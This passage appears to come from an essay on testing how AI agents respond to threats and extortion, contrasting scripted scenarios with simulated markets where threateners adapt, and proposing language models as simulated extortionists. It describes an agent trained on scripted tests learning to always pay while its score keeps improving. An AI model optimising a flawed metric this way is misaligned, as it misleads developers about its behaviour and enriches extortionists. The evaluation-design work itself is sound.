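Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios with Alice's payoffs. In each one, she presses the button if the target refuses. The next table compares the targets' losses in these scenarios with their losses when 95 of the 100 threateners can decide to stay away.

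| Targets' policy | Targets' loss, scripted threats | Targets' loss, threateners can stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Always concede | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Concede half the time | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Calibrated refusal | $730,000 | $36,500 |
| Always refuse | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |

In the scripted test, every additional concession saves $9,000, so always conceding comes out best even when the developer measures the targets' own losses. That measure favoured calibrated refusal in the first table. A better measure can't fix the test, because the agent's policy has no effect on how many threats it receives.

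Training on such scenarios would be worse than testing on them, because an agent that learned to keep as much money as possible would give in every time. The developer would see its score improve throughout training and would discover the problem only when other people noticed that the agent always paid.

### A test with threateners who adapt

A better test would let threateners learn about the agent and decide whether to threaten it. It could work like this:

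1. The developer creates many simulated markets, each with targets, threateners and ordinary trading partners. The agent under test plays some of the targets.
2. In each round, a threatener can trade, do nothing or threaten a target of its choice. It also chooses how much to demand and how much to spend on preparation.
3. The target can pay, refuse, bargain, spend money on protection or make an unprompted payment.
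4. The threatener then decides whether to carry out its threat, unless it has already committed itself.
5. Threateners see some or all of the target's past responses before the next round, and keep whatever they earn.

The developer would assign policies to markets at random, so that differences in the number of threats come from the policies and not from the kinds of threatener in each market. In some markets all the targets should follow the same policy, and in others only a few should. This would show whether a policy prevents threats or diverts them to other targets.

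To count tacit threats and advance payments, the developer can run the same markets with no buttons, with buttons only for the threateners, and with buttons for both sides. Suppose targets end with an average of $12,000 when nobody has a button, $10,500 when only threateners do, and $11,400 when both sides do. Threats then cost each target $1,500 on average, and the ability to retaliate recovers $900 of it. The $1,500 includes money that targets paid before anyone asked and trade they lost by being too suspicious. The developer doesn't have to decide what counts as a threat or who started the quarrel. Historians can't make this comparison because they can't rerun history without the weapons.

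The test would have to run for a long time, especially to be fair to calibrated refusal. If a target never pays, a threatener can soon learn to leave it alone. A target that paid a third of the time would refuse eight times in a row only about 4% of the time, so eight refusals in a row are strong evidence that threatening it is unprofitable. But if a target pays 30% of the time, a threatener needs to see roughly 750 responses to be reasonably sure that the rate is below a third. In a short test, calibrated refusal could attract many threats because the threateners had not yet learned that threats were unprofitable. Real threateners might not learn this either, so the developer should also report results for threateners that see only a few responses.

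Learning algorithms complicate the measurement because they try actions at random to see what happens. To the target, a threatener that experiments in 5% of rounds looks the same as one that is undeterred 5% of the time. The developer can report losses during learning separately, then turn off the experimentation and measure again.

Language models could play the threateners too, and might think of tactics that a simple algorithm would miss. But if a model's training made it reluctant to extort anyone, every policy would look safe. Before testing a new agent, the developer should therefore run the market with targets that follow the four policies in the first table. Targets that always pay should attract more threats and larger demands than targets that never pay. If they don't, either the threateners aren't adapting or they lack the information or freedom to do so.

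The developer could also bias the test in favour of refusal. If every threatener studies the target before deciding, a target that always refuses will never face a threat, and refusing will seem harmless. Some threateners should therefore commit to a threat before they learn anything about the target, and others should want to do harm for its own sake. The right number of each is unknown, so the developer should vary it and report where the ranking of policies changes.
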